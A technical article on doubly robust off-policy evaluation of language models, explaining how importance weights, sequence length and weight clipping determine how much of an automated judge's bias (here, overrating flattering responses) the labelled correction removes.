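# Clipped and self-normalized importance weights in doubly robust evaluation of language models

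## How a doubly robust estimate corrects a judge with old labels

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well one way of making decisions would perform, using records of decisions made another way. Researchers developed it for problems such as advertising and medical treatment, where websites and clinics keep logs of past choices and their outcomes. It also applies to language models, where the prompt is the situation, the response is the choice, and a quality score is the outcome. A developer who replaces one model with another often has human ratings of the old model's responses but none of the new model's. Off-policy evaluation uses the old ratings to estimate the new model's average quality.

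*OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) describes the problem for language models with two sets of responses and a cheap scorer, the judge. The first set comes from the older model, which together with its prompt and sampling settings is called the logging policy, or μ. Each response in this set has a label, a trusted but expensive score from people or from a stand-in for them. The second set consists of fresh, unlabelled responses from the new model, the target policy π, to prompts from the same source. The judge scores both sets, and is either a reward model (a network trained to predict human ratings) or a language model prompted to grade.

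Older applications usually assume that nobody can try the new policy before adopting it. But Landesberg and Narayan (2025) point out in *Causal Judge Evaluation* that with language models, generating text is cheap and labels are expensive. In their benchmark, a label cost about 16 times as much as a judge score, and the labels came from a stronger model. Human labels can cost far more.

### A running example

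Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1, and that the judge overrates flattering responses by 0.4 and scores all others correctly. The old model flattered in 1% of its responses, and the new model flatters in 30%. Within each kind of response, flattering or plain, both models write the same texts in the same proportions, so they differ only in how often they flatter.

The judge-only estimate, which the literature calls the direct method, measures the new model's quality by the average judge score on its fresh responses. Here it is 0.30 × 0.4 = 0.12 too high, and more fresh responses will not help because the judge will make the same mistake on them. Checking the judge against the old labels barely reveals the problem, since its average error on logged responses is 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.004, which most evaluators would accept. If the two models were equally good, the judge's scores would put the new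 one ahead by 0.12 − 0.004 = 0.116.

The numbers in this example are invented, but Landesberg and Narayan observed the same pattern. They calibrated a judge on one model's labelled responses and checked it on four other configurations. On three of them, its average error was statistically indistinguishable from zero. On the fourth, a model they had instructed to be confusing and unhelpful, its scores were on average 0.31 too high on the same 0-to-1 scale.

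### From weighted labels to weighted residuals

A second estimate ignores the judge and reweights the old labels. Each logged response receives a weight w, its probability under the target policy divided by its probability under the logging policy:

$$w(x,y)=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}$$

Here x is the prompt and y the response. In the example, a flattering response gets a weight of 0.30/0.01 = 30, because flattering responses make up 1% of the log but 30% of the new model's output. A plain response gets 0.70/0.99, or about 0.71. The average of weight times label is the importance-weighted estimate, or inverse propensity scoring. It is correct on average if the logging policy could have produced anything the target policy produces. Su, Dimakopoulou and colleagues (2020) state this overlap condition formally in *Doubly robust off-policy evaluation with shrinkage*, requiring μ to be positive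 wherever π is. The drawback is noise, because every label is multiplied by a weight that may be large.

The doubly robust estimate starts from the judge's average and uses the weighted labels only to repair it. Write z for the label and g for the judge's score. With N fresh responses (marked by tildes) and n logged ones, the estimate is

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{DR}}=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N} g(\tilde x_j,\tilde y_j)\;+\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\bigl(z_i-g(x_i,y_i)\bigr)$$

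The doubly robust estimate is the judge-only estimate plus a correction term. The correction term is a weighted average of residuals, where a residual is the label minus the judge's score on a logged response. The weights therefore multiply only the judge's error and the noise in the label, which together are usually much smaller than the label itself.

Why does this work? Let b be the judge error, the judge's score minus the true expected label, so that b is positive where the judge is too generous. Then the average of the correction term over possible logs is

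$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb E_\mu\bigl[w\,(z-g)\bigr] &= -\,\mathbb E_\mu\bigl[w\,b\bigr]\\
&= -\,\mathbb E_x\sum_y \mu(y\mid x)\,\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\;b(x,y)\\
&= -\,\mathbb E_\pi\bigl[b\bigr]
\end{aligned}$$

The first line holds because noise in individual labels averages out. In the second line, μ cancels once the average is written as a sum over responses, which leaves the negative of the judge's mean error under the target policy. The judge-only estimate is too high by that mean error, so the two cancel and the estimate is unbiased.

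In the running example, a log of 1,000 labelled responses contains about ten that flatter. Each of these has a residual of −0.4 and a weight of 30, so it contributes −0.4 × 30 / 1,000 = −0.012 to the correction term. Ten of them add up to −0.12, the required correction. The other 990 have residuals that average zero, so they contribute only label noise. Without weights, the correction would be −0.004, leaving 0.116 of the error.

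The guarantee applies to the average over many possible logs. If a particular log contained six flattering responses instead of ten, the correction would be −0.072. Even with noiseless labels, the correction here has a standard error of about 0.04, a third of the error it is supposed to remove.

A common summary of this loss of precision is the effective sample size (ESS), the number of equally weighted responses that would be as informative:

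$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{\bigl(\sum_i w_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The ESS is n when all weights are equal and near 1 when a single weight dominates. The thousand labels in the example have an ESS of about 105. Real responses usually have weights far more extreme than the example's 30 and 0.71.

The judge must also be fixed independently of the labels used in the correction term. A reward model trained on those same labels will fit them too closely, so its residuals will be smaller than its errors on new text. The usual remedy is to train the model on one part of the labelled data and compute the correction on another.

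### What "doubly robust" promises

*Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) introduced the doubly robust estimate to the evaluation of decision policies. The paper traces the estimate's form to survey statistics of the 1970s and explains it with a survey in which some of the people contacted do not answer. A statistician can model who answers and weight the replies accordingly, or can predict the missing opinions from age, sex and income. The doubly robust estimate combines both methods and is unbiased if either the response model or the prediction is accurate.

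For language models, it is enough for either the weights or the judge to be accurate. If the weights are right, the derivation above holds however bad the judge is. If the judge is right on average for every response, the residuals average zero whatever weights multiply them.

In practice neither is exactly right, so the more useful result is the size of the error that remains. Let ŵ be the weight actually used and w the true one. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, prove a result that, in the present notation, reads

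$$\text{bias}=\mathbb E_\pi\!\left[\Bigl(1-\frac{\hat w}{w}\Bigr)\,b\right]$$

The bias is the relative error of the weight times the judge's error, averaged over the target policy's responses. Setting every ŵ to zero gives the judge-only estimate, with its full bias. If no weight is off by more than 10% and the judge's average absolute error is 0.12, the bias cannot exceed 0.012. The method is appealing largely because moderate errors in the weights and the judge produce only a small bias.

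But the formula multiplies the weight's error by the judge's error for each response before averaging, so the bias depends on whether both are wrong on the same responses. In the running example, the evaluator could get the weights of plain responses badly wrong without causing any bias, because the judge is right about those responses. If flattering responses get a weight of 15 when they should get 30, half the judge's error remains and the estimate is 0.06 too high. A weight of 75 would overcorrect and make the estimate 0.18 too low, which is worse than using the judge alone.

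There is some reason to expect the judge's errors and the errors from clipping to fall on the same responses. Dudík and Erhan warn that a reward predictor built without knowledge of the new policy may be accurate mainly on actions that policy seldom takes. The responses with the largest weights are those the old model rarely wrote, so a judge tuned on the old model's output has been tuned least on them. Clipping replaces every weight above a threshold with the threshold, so it changes exactly these weights and gives up the guarantee.

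The early experiments do not test this danger. The 2011 paper turned nine public classification datasets into decision problems by revealing the outcome of one randomly chosen class per example. A predictor alone was clearly biased, while the importance-weighted and doubly robust estimates were not. The doubly robust estimate had the smaller overall error of the two. But the experimenters set the logging probabilities themselves, and the datasets had between 4 and 26 classes, so the weights were known exactly and none could exceed 26.

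### Computing the weight of a whole response

A language model writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. To obtain the sequence weight, the evaluator feeds the logged response through each model and reads off the probability that the model gives to each token actually present. The models generate nothing at this stage. The procedure goes by the name of teacher forcing. Adding up the logarithms gives a total for each model, and the weight is the exponential of the difference:

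$$w=\exp\Bigl(\sum_t \log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{1:t-1})-\sum_t \log\mu(y_t\mid x,y_{1:t-1})\Bigr)$$

If the two models divide text into tokens differently, each total uses its own model's tokens.

Small differences per token can produce a weight of 30. The logarithm of 30 is 3.4, so in a response of 200 tokens the new model only needs to give each token a probability 1.7% higher, on average, than the old model did. Similarly, a measurement error of 0.01 in each token's log probability, always in the same direction, adds up to 2 over 200 tokens and changes the weight by a factor of more than seven.

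The probabilities must also be those of the policy that wrote the text, with the same system prompt and temperature. Temperature controls how strongly sampling favours likely tokens. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer et al., 2025) defines log-probabilities as the values at temperature 1. Converting them to another temperature requires rescaling and renormalizing over the entire vocabulary at every position, so a list of the few most likely tokens is not enough. At temperature 0, the logging policy has, in principle, only one possible response to each prompt, so the overlap condition fails for any target policy that can write something else.

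For the logging policy, it is enough to save the probabilities when the response is written, which Dudík and Erhan's paper calls "perfect logging". The target policy did not write the logged response, so its provider must offer to score text that someone else supplies. Many services that advertise log-probabilities do not offer this. The feature that Dong (2025) announced for Google's models in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* covers the token the model chose and its top alternatives. FuriosaAI's *OpenAI-Compatible API with Logprobs*, which documents a server for open models, lists "logprobs" for generated tokens and a separate "prompt_logprobs" for text in the prompt.

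Many commercial services give limited or no access to log-probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues found that 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, returned log-probabilities, and those returned between 5 and 20 per position. According to O'Reilly's *Don't Blame the Model*, OpenAI provides none for its GPT-5 models, Anthropic has never provided any, and Google gives the top 20. Google's support may be shrinking. A user's post on its developer forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, reports that those two models return none, although Gemini 2.5 Flash returns them. Landesberg and Narayan found that none of the three companies supported scoring supplied text for chat models. They found only Fireworks AI reliable for this among hosts of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

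Hidden reasoning also makes exact importance weights hard to compute. Many models now write a long chain of reasoning before the answer, and O'Reilly notes that the major providers show only summaries of it. The probability of the visible answer is a sum over all the reasoning that might have led to it, which nobody can compute. An evaluator could instead weight the reasoning and the answer together as one sequence, but this requires the full reasoning text. Exact weights are therefore mostly useful to people who run both models themselves, such as a laboratory comparing its own releases or a team working with open-weight models.

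Even when log-probabilities are available, they are less exact than the formula implies. Chauvin and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the same one-letter prompt repeatedly for two weeks, and the log-probabilities fluctuated throughout. They attribute such variation to the other requests a server processes in the same batch and to differences between the machines handling the requests.

Landesberg and Narayan measured how errors of this kind affect sequence weights. One of their target policies was a clone of the logging policy, with the same model and prompt but a different random seed. Every true weight was therefore 1, and the ESS should have been 100% of the sample. It was 26%, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.7 in the weights. In advertising, the weights are the dependable part of a doubly robust estimate because the system often sets and records the logging probability itself,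 but for language models the weights need checking too.

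## Why unmodified sequence weights usually correct almost nothing

The running example had only two weights, 30 and 0.71, because the two models differed in a single habit. Real models differ a little at almost every token, and the weight of a response is the product of the probability ratios at all its tokens. Suppose the new model's probability for each token is about 10% higher or lower than the old model's, so that each token multiplies the weight by 1.105 or 0.905. A 400-token response with 220 increases and 180 decreases then has a weight of about 55. With 180 increases and 220 decreases, the weight is about 0.02.

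Downs must also be slightly more common than ups. The old model chose the logged tokens, so the ratio at each token must average one over its choices, for the same reason that whole weights average one. With ratios of 1.105 and 0.905, that requires ups 47.5% of the time. A typical logged response of 400 tokens therefore has 190 ups and 210 downs. The ups cancel all but 20 of the downs, so the weight is 0.905 to the power 20, or about 0.135, even though every ratio is close to one.

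### The log-normal model

The logarithm of a weight is a sum with one term per token, and sums of many small terms tend towards a normal distribution. Let s be the standard deviation of one token's log ratio and T the number of tokens. If the terms are roughly independent, log w has variance σ² = Ts², and w itself is approximately log-normal. The mean m of log w under the logging policy then follows from the requirement that weights average one:

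$$\mathbb E_\mu[w]=e^{\,m+\sigma^2/2}=1\quad\Rightarrow\quad m=-\frac{\sigma^2}{2}$$

Half of all logged responses have a log weight below m, so the median weight is exp(−σ²/2). For a large log, the ESS as a share of n approaches the squared mean of the weights divided by their mean square:

$$\frac{\mathrm{ESS}}{n}\approx\frac{(\mathbb E_\mu[w])^2}{\mathbb E_\mu[w^2]}=\frac{1}{e^{\,2m+2\sigma^2}}=e^{-\sigma^2}$$

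With s = 0.1, as in the example of ups and downs, the model gives:

| Tokens (T) | σ² | Median weight | ESS/n | Share of logged responses that carry half the total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.61 | 37% | 16% |
| 400 | 4 | 0.135 | 1.8% | 2.3% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.0067 | 0.0045% | 0.08% |

At 1,000 tokens, the heaviest responses, about one in every 1,280 logged, together hold half of the total weight. A log of 1,000 labelled responses has a 46% chance of containing none of them. The ESS formula gives 0.045 for a log of this size, but an ESS computed from data is always at least one, so it will be too high.

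The best evidence for the model comes from reinforcement learning, where developers compare a language model with a slightly older version of itself. In *Clip Your Sequences Fairly*, Mao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) use a central limit theorem to argue that the log ratio of a long response should be close to normal, with a standard deviation proportional to the square root of its length. In 217,454 responses from a training run, they found that the spread grew roughly as the square root of length, at 0.0304 per token, and that the distribution was very close to normal within two standard deviations of its mean.

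Beyond that range the tails were slightly heavier than normal. In the 1,000-token row of the table, the responses that carry half the weight lie more than three standard deviations above the mean, where the normal approximation is least certain, so the model's median is more reliable than its ESS. The assumed mean also has weaker support. Exactly log-normal weights would need an average log ratio of −4.6 at 10,000 tokens, but Mao and colleagues set the average to zero because they found it small compared with the spread. A model and its recent predecessor are also much closer than two separately released models, so s is likely to exceed 0.03 when an evaluator compares two such models.

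### A correction that is either missing or enormous

The weights have an expected value of one, but their average in any one log of long responses is usually far below one, because the log is missing the few responses with very large weights. The correction term multiplies the judge's residuals by these weights, so it shrinks with them, however wrong the judge is.

Xiang and colleagues made this precise in September 2026, in the second proposition of their paper. Write w̄ for the average weight in a log and C for the largest possible size of a residual. Suppose that w̄ is at most a with probability at least 1 − d, and that the judge-only estimate is wrong by at least b with probability at least 1 − d. Then, with probability at least 1 − 2d,

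$$\bigl|\hat V_{\mathrm{DR}}-V\bigr|\;\ge\; b-C\,a$$

The correction term cannot exceed C times the average weight, so it is at most Ca. It can therefore remove at most Ca of the judge's error, which leaves at least b − Ca.

The second half of the proposition concerns the rare logs in which w̄ is large. Suppose the average weight is below 0.01 in 95% of logs. Since it must equal one overall, the other 5% of logs need an average weight of about 0.99/0.05, or 20, and their corrections are roughly twenty times too big. If every residual is at least c, this gives a lower bound on the variance:

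$$\operatorname{Var}\bigl(\hat V_{\mathrm{DR}}\bigr)\;\ge\;(1-2\kappa)\left[\frac{c^2(1-a)^2}{d}-C^2\right]$$

Here κ, which must be below ½, limits how strongly the correction covaries with the judge-only estimate. It is zero when the fresh and logged responses are independent.

The proposition assumes that every residual lies between two positive numbers, c and C, which means the judge underrates every response, and few judges do. However, the proof of the first bound uses only the limit C, so that bound also holds for a judge that is too generous on some responses and too harsh on others. The variance bound needs the full assumption, because residuals of opposite sign could cancel even when their weights are large. To test that bound, Xiang and colleagues had to lower their predictor by 20 points to make every residual positive.

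Their simulation shows both kinds of failure. Each "response" was five random numbers, the exact weights were known, and a parameter τ set the distance between the two policies. Each of the 200 repetitions used 1,000 labelled and 2,000 unlabelled responses.

| Shift τ | 95th percentile of average weight | Judge-only error (5th percentile) | Mean error of doubly robust estimate | Standard deviation of that error |
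|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.37 | 3.97 | 0.96 | 1.19 |
| 2 | 2.72 | 5.96 | 6.42 | 16.30 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 7.95 | 8.23 | 5.11 |
| 4 | 0.0006 | 9.85 | 9.88 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.0000 | 11.42 | 11.45 | 0.02 |

At τ = 1 the correction removes most of the judge's error. At τ = 2 a few very large weights make the estimate erratic, and its average error is no smaller than the judge's. By τ = 4 the correction has vanished, and the doubly robust estimate is effectively the same as the judge-only estimate. It also varies very little between repetitions, so someone who judged it by its spread would trust it most at this point, even though it leaves the judge's error uncorrected. From τ = 2 onwards, averaging the residuals without weights gave smaller errors.

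The first bound is uninformative at τ = 1 and 2, where b − Ca is negative. At τ = 3 it guarantees an error of at least 5.0, and the smallest error among the repetitions that met its conditions was 6.1. At τ = 4 the bound is almost as large as the error itself. The variance bound held for the three smaller shifts, but Xiang and colleagues could not check it for the other two because the correction was nearly identical in most of the 200 repetitions, which left too little variation to measure.

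### How many labels would be enough

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, give a general answer. It depends on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the target policy from the logging policy, which is the average log weight over the target policy's own responses:

$$D=\mathbb E_\pi[\log w]$$

They prove that a sample size of about exp(D) is necessary and sufficient for accurate importance sampling if log w stays fairly close to its average. Under the log-normal model, D is σ²/2, so the cases in the three rows of the first table require about 2, 7 and 148 labels. D is proportional to response length, so doubling the length squares the number of labels required. At 4,000 tokens, that number is exp(20), or about 485 million.

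These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates. The theorem leaves a margin of a few standard deviations of log w on either side, and at 1,000 tokens one standard deviation changes the number of labels required by a factor of 24. A cautious evaluator would want several thousand labels at that length rather than 148.

To prove that the sample size is necessary, Chatterjee and Diaconis consider the hardest quantity to estimate, which turns out to be the number one. Its importance-weighted estimate is just the average weight. With n = exp(D − t) labels, for any t of at least zero and any δ between zero and one, they show that

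$$P\bigl(\bar w\ge 1-\delta\bigr)\;\le\; e^{-t/2}+\frac{P_\pi\bigl(\log w\le D-t/2\bigr)}{1-\delta}$$

The hardest case for an evaluator is a judge that overrates every response by the same amount, because the correction is then that amount times the average weight. With 1,000 labels, responses of 4,000 tokens, and again s = 0.1, the inequality implies at most a 30% chance that the correction reaches half its proper size. Calculating directly from the log-normal model gives a chance of about 2%.

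For 1,000-token responses, the ESS implies a much larger requirement of exp(σ²), or about 22,000, the square of 148. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains that the ESS depends on squared weights, so rare responses with the largest weights dominate it, whereas the KL divergence averages log weights, which reduces the influence of those responses. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) derives both requirements, each for its own class of quantities, and the KL version covers cases where the weights have infinite variance. With a sample size between the two, an evaluator will often get a tolerable correction but occasionally a terrible one, so the larger number is the right one for anyone who must avoid terrible corrections.

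Neither number fits the running example well, because the judge in that example errs only on flattering responses. Chatterjee and Diaconis have a separate theorem for rare events, which *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) restates and refines. The theorem uses the KL divergence from the target policy restricted to the rare event. The texts of the new model's flattering responses make up 1% of the log. Restricting the new model to flattering responses makes these texts 100 times as concentrated as they are in the log, so the required sample is about 100 labels.

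With exactly 100 labels and no label noise, the chance that the log contains no flattering response is 0.99 to the power 100, or 37%. The correction is then zero and the estimate stays 0.12 too high. There is also a 37% chance of exactly one flattering response, which gives the right correction of −0.12. In the remaining 26% of cases, there are two or more, so the correction is at least twice what it should be and the estimate is at least 0.12 too low.

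The only warning for the evaluator whose log has no flattering responses is that the average weight is 0.71 instead of one. The weights are all equal, so the ESS is 100 out of 100, and the judge's scores match every label. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that error estimates computed from the weighted sample itself have this problem in general. Their example uses the distributions of the number of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin and of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The estimated standard error stayed fairly small for every sample size up to a million, but comparison with the known answer showed that it was misleading.

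### Weights measured on real responses

Landesberg and Narayan computed sequence weights for 4,961 prompts, with Llama 3.3 70B as the logging policy. They report the ESS and a tail index, which describes how quickly very large weights become rare. The tail index is α if the probability of a weight above x falls in proportion to x^(−α). The weights have infinite variance if α is 2 or below, and also an infinite mean if α is 1 or below.

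| Target policy | ESS | Equivalent number of responses | Tail index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the logging policy | 26.2% | 1,300 | 1.08 |
| Same model, different system prompt | 0.6% | 30 | 0.56 |
| Larger model (Llama 3.1 405B) | 0.7% | 35 | 0.32 |
| Model told to be unhelpful | 0.4% | 20 | 0.13 |

Changing the system prompt alone reduced the effective sample size of nearly 5,000 responses to 30. For the larger model, the weights ranged over about 130 orders of magnitude.

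Exact weights always have a mean of one, so their true tail index cannot be below one. Estimates below one can arise when a few thousand responses are sampled from a very wide log-normal distribution, or when the likelihoods contain errors. But a log-normal distribution wide enough to explain these estimates would have an even lower ESS than the one observed. The log-normal model therefore describes the weights roughly, but not accurately enough to predict exact figures.

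Perfect likelihoods would not solve the problem. Landesberg and Narayan ran a simulation with exact weights, a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens and responses of 25 to 400 tokens. They counted a logged response as typical of the target policy if its surprisal per token under that policy was no higher than the 90th percentile for the policy's own responses. For medium and large differences between the policies, the share of typical responses fell from over 80% at 25 tokens to under 1% at 400. The error of the importance-weighted estimate grew 20- to 50-fold.

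In that simulation, the quality score depended only on the first token, so a weight for that token alone would have been enough, and the later tokens only added noise. Real quality usually depends on more than the first token, but wording differences between two models add the same kind of noise whenever they do not affect the score.

Landesberg and Narayan also calculate that a KL divergence of 0.03 per token, which they consider tiny, leaves the log with negligible coverage at typical response lengths. The exp(D) rule requires about 20 labels for that divergence at 100 tokens and 3.3 million at 500. Importance weighting may therefore still work for short answers or for two nearly identical models.

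### Errors in the computed likelihoods

The copied model's true weights are all one, so only scoring errors can have lowered its ESS. If the errors in the log weights were normally distributed, an ESS of 26% would imply a standard deviation of 1.16, and a typical weight would be too high or too low by a factor of about three. In a 400-token response, independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.06 per token would be enough to produce this.

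The copy's tail index was 1.08, whereas normally distributed errors of that size would give an index above 2. This suggests that the errors were not so evenly spread, and that a minority of responses had very large ones. Landesberg and Narayan list possible causes: mismatched tokenization, servers that return different values for identical requests, and rounding when many log-probabilities are added. The 26% remained after they had discarded 39 of the original 5,000 prompts because of failed or missing scores.

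The same problem arises in training. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, note that generation and training software can assign different probabilities to the same response because of numerical precision, hardware and implementation. They therefore do not expect an ESS of 100% even when both programs run the same model, and they use the ESS measured in that case as their baseline. An evaluator can get a similar baseline by scoring a copy of the logging policy before scoring the new policy.

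Landesberg and Narayan say they cannot cleanly separate how much of the collapse for the changed policies comes from bad scoring and how much from real differences between the models. A rough estimate is possible if the scoring errors are independent of the true weights and as large for the changed policies as for the copy. The observed ESS share is then the true share multiplied by 26%. Dividing by 26% gives a true share between 1.5% and 2.7% for the three changed policies, so exact likelihoods would have raised the ESS about fourfold, but only to roughly 75 to 135 responses. Scoring errors may be larger between two different models, in which case this estimate understates their effect.

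Errors in the log-probabilities can be caught early. Landesberg and Narayan recommend sending the same request several times and requiring the log-probabilities to match to within 10⁻⁷. They also check that the log-probability of the prompt and response together equals the sum of the two parts, and discard any response that fails.

Scoring errors cause bias as well as noise. An error of +1 in the log multiplies a weight by 2.7, which raises it by more than an error of −1 lowers it, so errors that average zero in the log raise the average weight. With normally distributed errors of the size inferred from the copy, the computed weights would average 1.95 instead of 1. In the running example, the expected correction would be −0.23 instead of −0.12, which would move the estimate from 0.12 too high to 0.11 too low.

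## Clipping: how much of the judge's error stays

Clipping, the simplest remedy for extreme weights, caps them at a threshold c. With c = 10 in the running example, flattering responses get a weight of 10 instead of 30, while plain responses keep their weight of 0.71. Each of the ten or so flattering responses in a log of 1,000 adds −0.4 × 10 / 1,000 = −0.004 to the correction term, or −0.04 in all. Removing the judge's error would require a correction of −0.12, so the estimate stays 0.08 too high.

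The cap makes the correction steadier. With noiseless labels, the correction's standard error falls from about 0.04 to 0.013, and the ESS rises from 105 to 428. These two figures don't show the bias, which leaves the clipped estimate more than six of its own standard errors from the truth. In this example, clipping at 10 reduces the overall error only if the log has fewer than about 200 labels, because with more labels the added bias outweighs the reduction in noise.

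### A formula for the remaining bias

Su and colleagues start from the fact that the estimate is unbiased when it uses the true weights w. Any bias must then come from the difference between w and the weights actually used, ŵ. They work with the size of the bias. Keeping its sign gives

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{bias} &= \mathbb E_\mu\bigl[(\hat w-w)(z-g)\bigr]\\
&= \mathbb E_\mu\bigl[(w-\hat w)\,b\bigr]\\
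&= \mathbb E_\pi\Bigl[\Bigl(1-\frac{\hat w}{w}\Bigr)b\Bigr]\\
&= \mathbb E_\pi\Bigl[\Bigl(1-\frac{c}{w}\Bigr)_{+}\,b\Bigr]
\end{aligned}$$

The second line uses the expected residual, −b. The third divides by w to replace the average over the log with an average over the target policy, which gives the general bias formula from earlier. The last line inserts the clipped weight, the smaller of w and c. The subscript + sets negative values to zero, because responses with weights below c keep their full correction.

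The factor 1 − c/w is the fraction of the judge's error that stays on a given response. It is 50% for a weight of twice the threshold and 90% for a weight of ten times the threshold. A flattering response has a weight of 30, so two-thirds of the judge's error on it stays, and 0.30 × ⅔ × 0.4 gives the 0.08 found above. Labelling more of the old model's responses reduces the noise in the estimate but not this bias, because the formula does not depend on the number of labels.

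### The uncorrected share

Averaging the same factor over all the target policy's responses gives the uncorrected share, U:

$$U=\mathbb E_\pi\Bigl[\Bigl(1-\frac cw\Bigr)_{+}\Bigr]=\mathbb E_\mu\bigl[(w-c)_{+}\bigr]=\mathbb E_\mu[w]-\mathbb E_\mu[\min(w,c)]=1-\mathbb E_\mu[\min(w,c)]$$

Capping a weight w at c removes (w − c)₊, and true weights average one. The uncorrected share is therefore one minus the mean clipped weight, which an evaluator can estimate without labels or judge scores.

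In the running example, the mean clipped weight is 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 0.71 = 0.80, so the uncorrected share is 20%. But 67% of the judge's error stays, because the judge errs only on the responses that the cap affects. If the judge overrated every response by the same amount, 20% of its error would stay.

The bias is at most the uncorrected share times the judge's largest error. In the example, this limit is 0.20 × 0.4 = 0.08, and the bias equals it. Su and colleagues use a cruder bound. They assume that no residual is larger than one, so the bias is at most the average difference between the true and modified weights, which for clipping is U. From this bound, they also derive clipping as the solution of an optimization problem.

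Some evaluators discard large weights instead of capping them. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012), a paper on advertising systems, uses "clipped" for weights that are set to zero because they exceed a threshold. Discarding leaves the entire error of the affected responses in the estimate. In the running example, the uncorrected share would be 30% and the full bias of 0.12 would remain. At the same threshold, capping never leaves a larger uncorrected share than discarding.

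Another variant, which Dudík and colleagues mention in a footnote, sets a minimum for the logging probability, the denominator of the weight. This suits a website that chooses among a few dozen advertisements. But a response of a few hundred tokens usually has such a small probability that any ordinary minimum would push nearly every weight to almost zero, leaving essentially the judge-only estimate.

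### A pull towards the judge

Evaluators also clip estimates that use weighted labels without a judge, and there the effect is different. Dudík and colleagues show that the true expected label then takes the place of the judge error in the bias formula. Call it q. With clipped weights the bias is

$$\text{bias}_{\text{weighted labels}}=-\,\mathbb E_\pi\Bigl[\Bigl(1-\frac{c}{w}\Bigr)_{+}\,q\Bigr]$$

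If labels cannot be negative, this estimate is never too high on average. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* shows that when outcomes lie between 0 and M, the true value exceeds the expected clipped estimate by at most M(1 − w), where w is the mean modified weight. The paper attributes this gap to the old system exploring too little. If the gap is wide, the paper recommends changing how the data are collected, because more data of the same kind would mainly reduce sampling noise.

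The doubly robust estimate's error has no such known direction. Suppose every response in the running example has a true quality of 0.6. With c = 10, the weighted labels alone would put the new model at 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.48, and the doubly robust estimate would put it at 0.68. The two models are equally good, and the old model's labels average 0.6, so the weighted labels would rank the new model below the old one and the doubly robust estimate would rank it above. Landesberg and Narayan warn that rankings can be inverted in this way when a judge's bias differs between policies, for example when the judge overrates sycophantic responses.

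Extreme clipping is also harder to notice in the doubly robust estimate than in the weighted-label estimate. As c approaches zero, the weighted-label estimate falls to zero, while the doubly robust estimate approaches the judge-only estimate, which looks like an ordinary score.

A partial correction can make the estimate worse than ignoring the labels and using the judge alone. Suppose the judge still overrates flattering responses by 0.4 but also underrates plain ones by about 0.17. These errors cancel over the new model's responses, so the judge-only estimate is correct. With c = 10, the correction removes all of the error on plain responses but only a third of the error on flattering ones, which makes the corrected estimate 0.08 too high.

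### The effect of length

The log-normal model from the previous section gives the uncorrected share in closed form. Among the target policy's own responses, log w has the same variance σ² as in the log, but its mean is +σ²/2 instead of −σ²/2. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution,

$$U=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sigma^2/2-\ln c}{\sigma}\right)-c\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{-\sigma^2/2-\ln c}{\sigma}\right)$$

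The first term is the probability that a response from the target policy has a weight above c. The second term is the part of the correction that the capped weights still supply: c times the probability that a logged response exceeds the threshold. With a spread of s = 0.1 per token, as before, the formula gives:

| Tokens | Logged responses with w > 10 | Target-policy responses with w > 10 | Uncorrected share, c = 10 | Uncorrected share, c = 100 |
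|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.25% | 3.6% | 1% | under 0.001% |
| 400 | 1.6% | 44% | 28% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 80% | 70% | 43% |
| 4,000 | 0.02% | 99.7% | 99.5% | 99% |

The number of clipped weights is a poor guide to how much clipping affects the estimate. For responses of 1,000 tokens, a threshold of 10 changes about one weight in a hundred but leaves 70% of the target policy's probability uncorrected. At 4,000 tokens, a log of 1,000 responses has an 81% chance of containing no weight above 10, in which case the evaluator would see no clipping even though the estimate would still be the judge's.

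At 4,000 tokens, almost every log would lack the correction even without the cap. At intermediate lengths, clipping has the benefit of making the correction predictable. With 1,000 labelled responses of 1,000 tokens each, the mean clipped weight is 0.30, give or take 0.04. If the judge is wrong by the same amount everywhere, a clipped correction will remove roughly 30% of that error in nearly every log. The unclipped correction is right on average only because a few logs produce enormous corrections.

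In reinforcement learning, Mao and colleagues found that a fixed clip range, with lower and upper bounds, affects long responses more often than short ones. When they let the logarithm of the threshold grow with the square root of the response length, clipping rates became much more even. For evaluation, this rule would raise the threshold too slowly. If ln c is set to one standard deviation of log w, the uncorrected share still rises from 13% at 100 tokens to 33% at 400 and 60% at 1,000. Keeping the share constant would require ln c to grow roughly in proportion to length, so c would grow exponentially and clipping would again let extreme weights through.

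Length matters even more because many judges favor long answers. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) includes a grading prompt worded to counter this bias in GPT models. The formula implies that clipping corrects the bias least where the bias causes the most error, though this is an inference, not a measured result.

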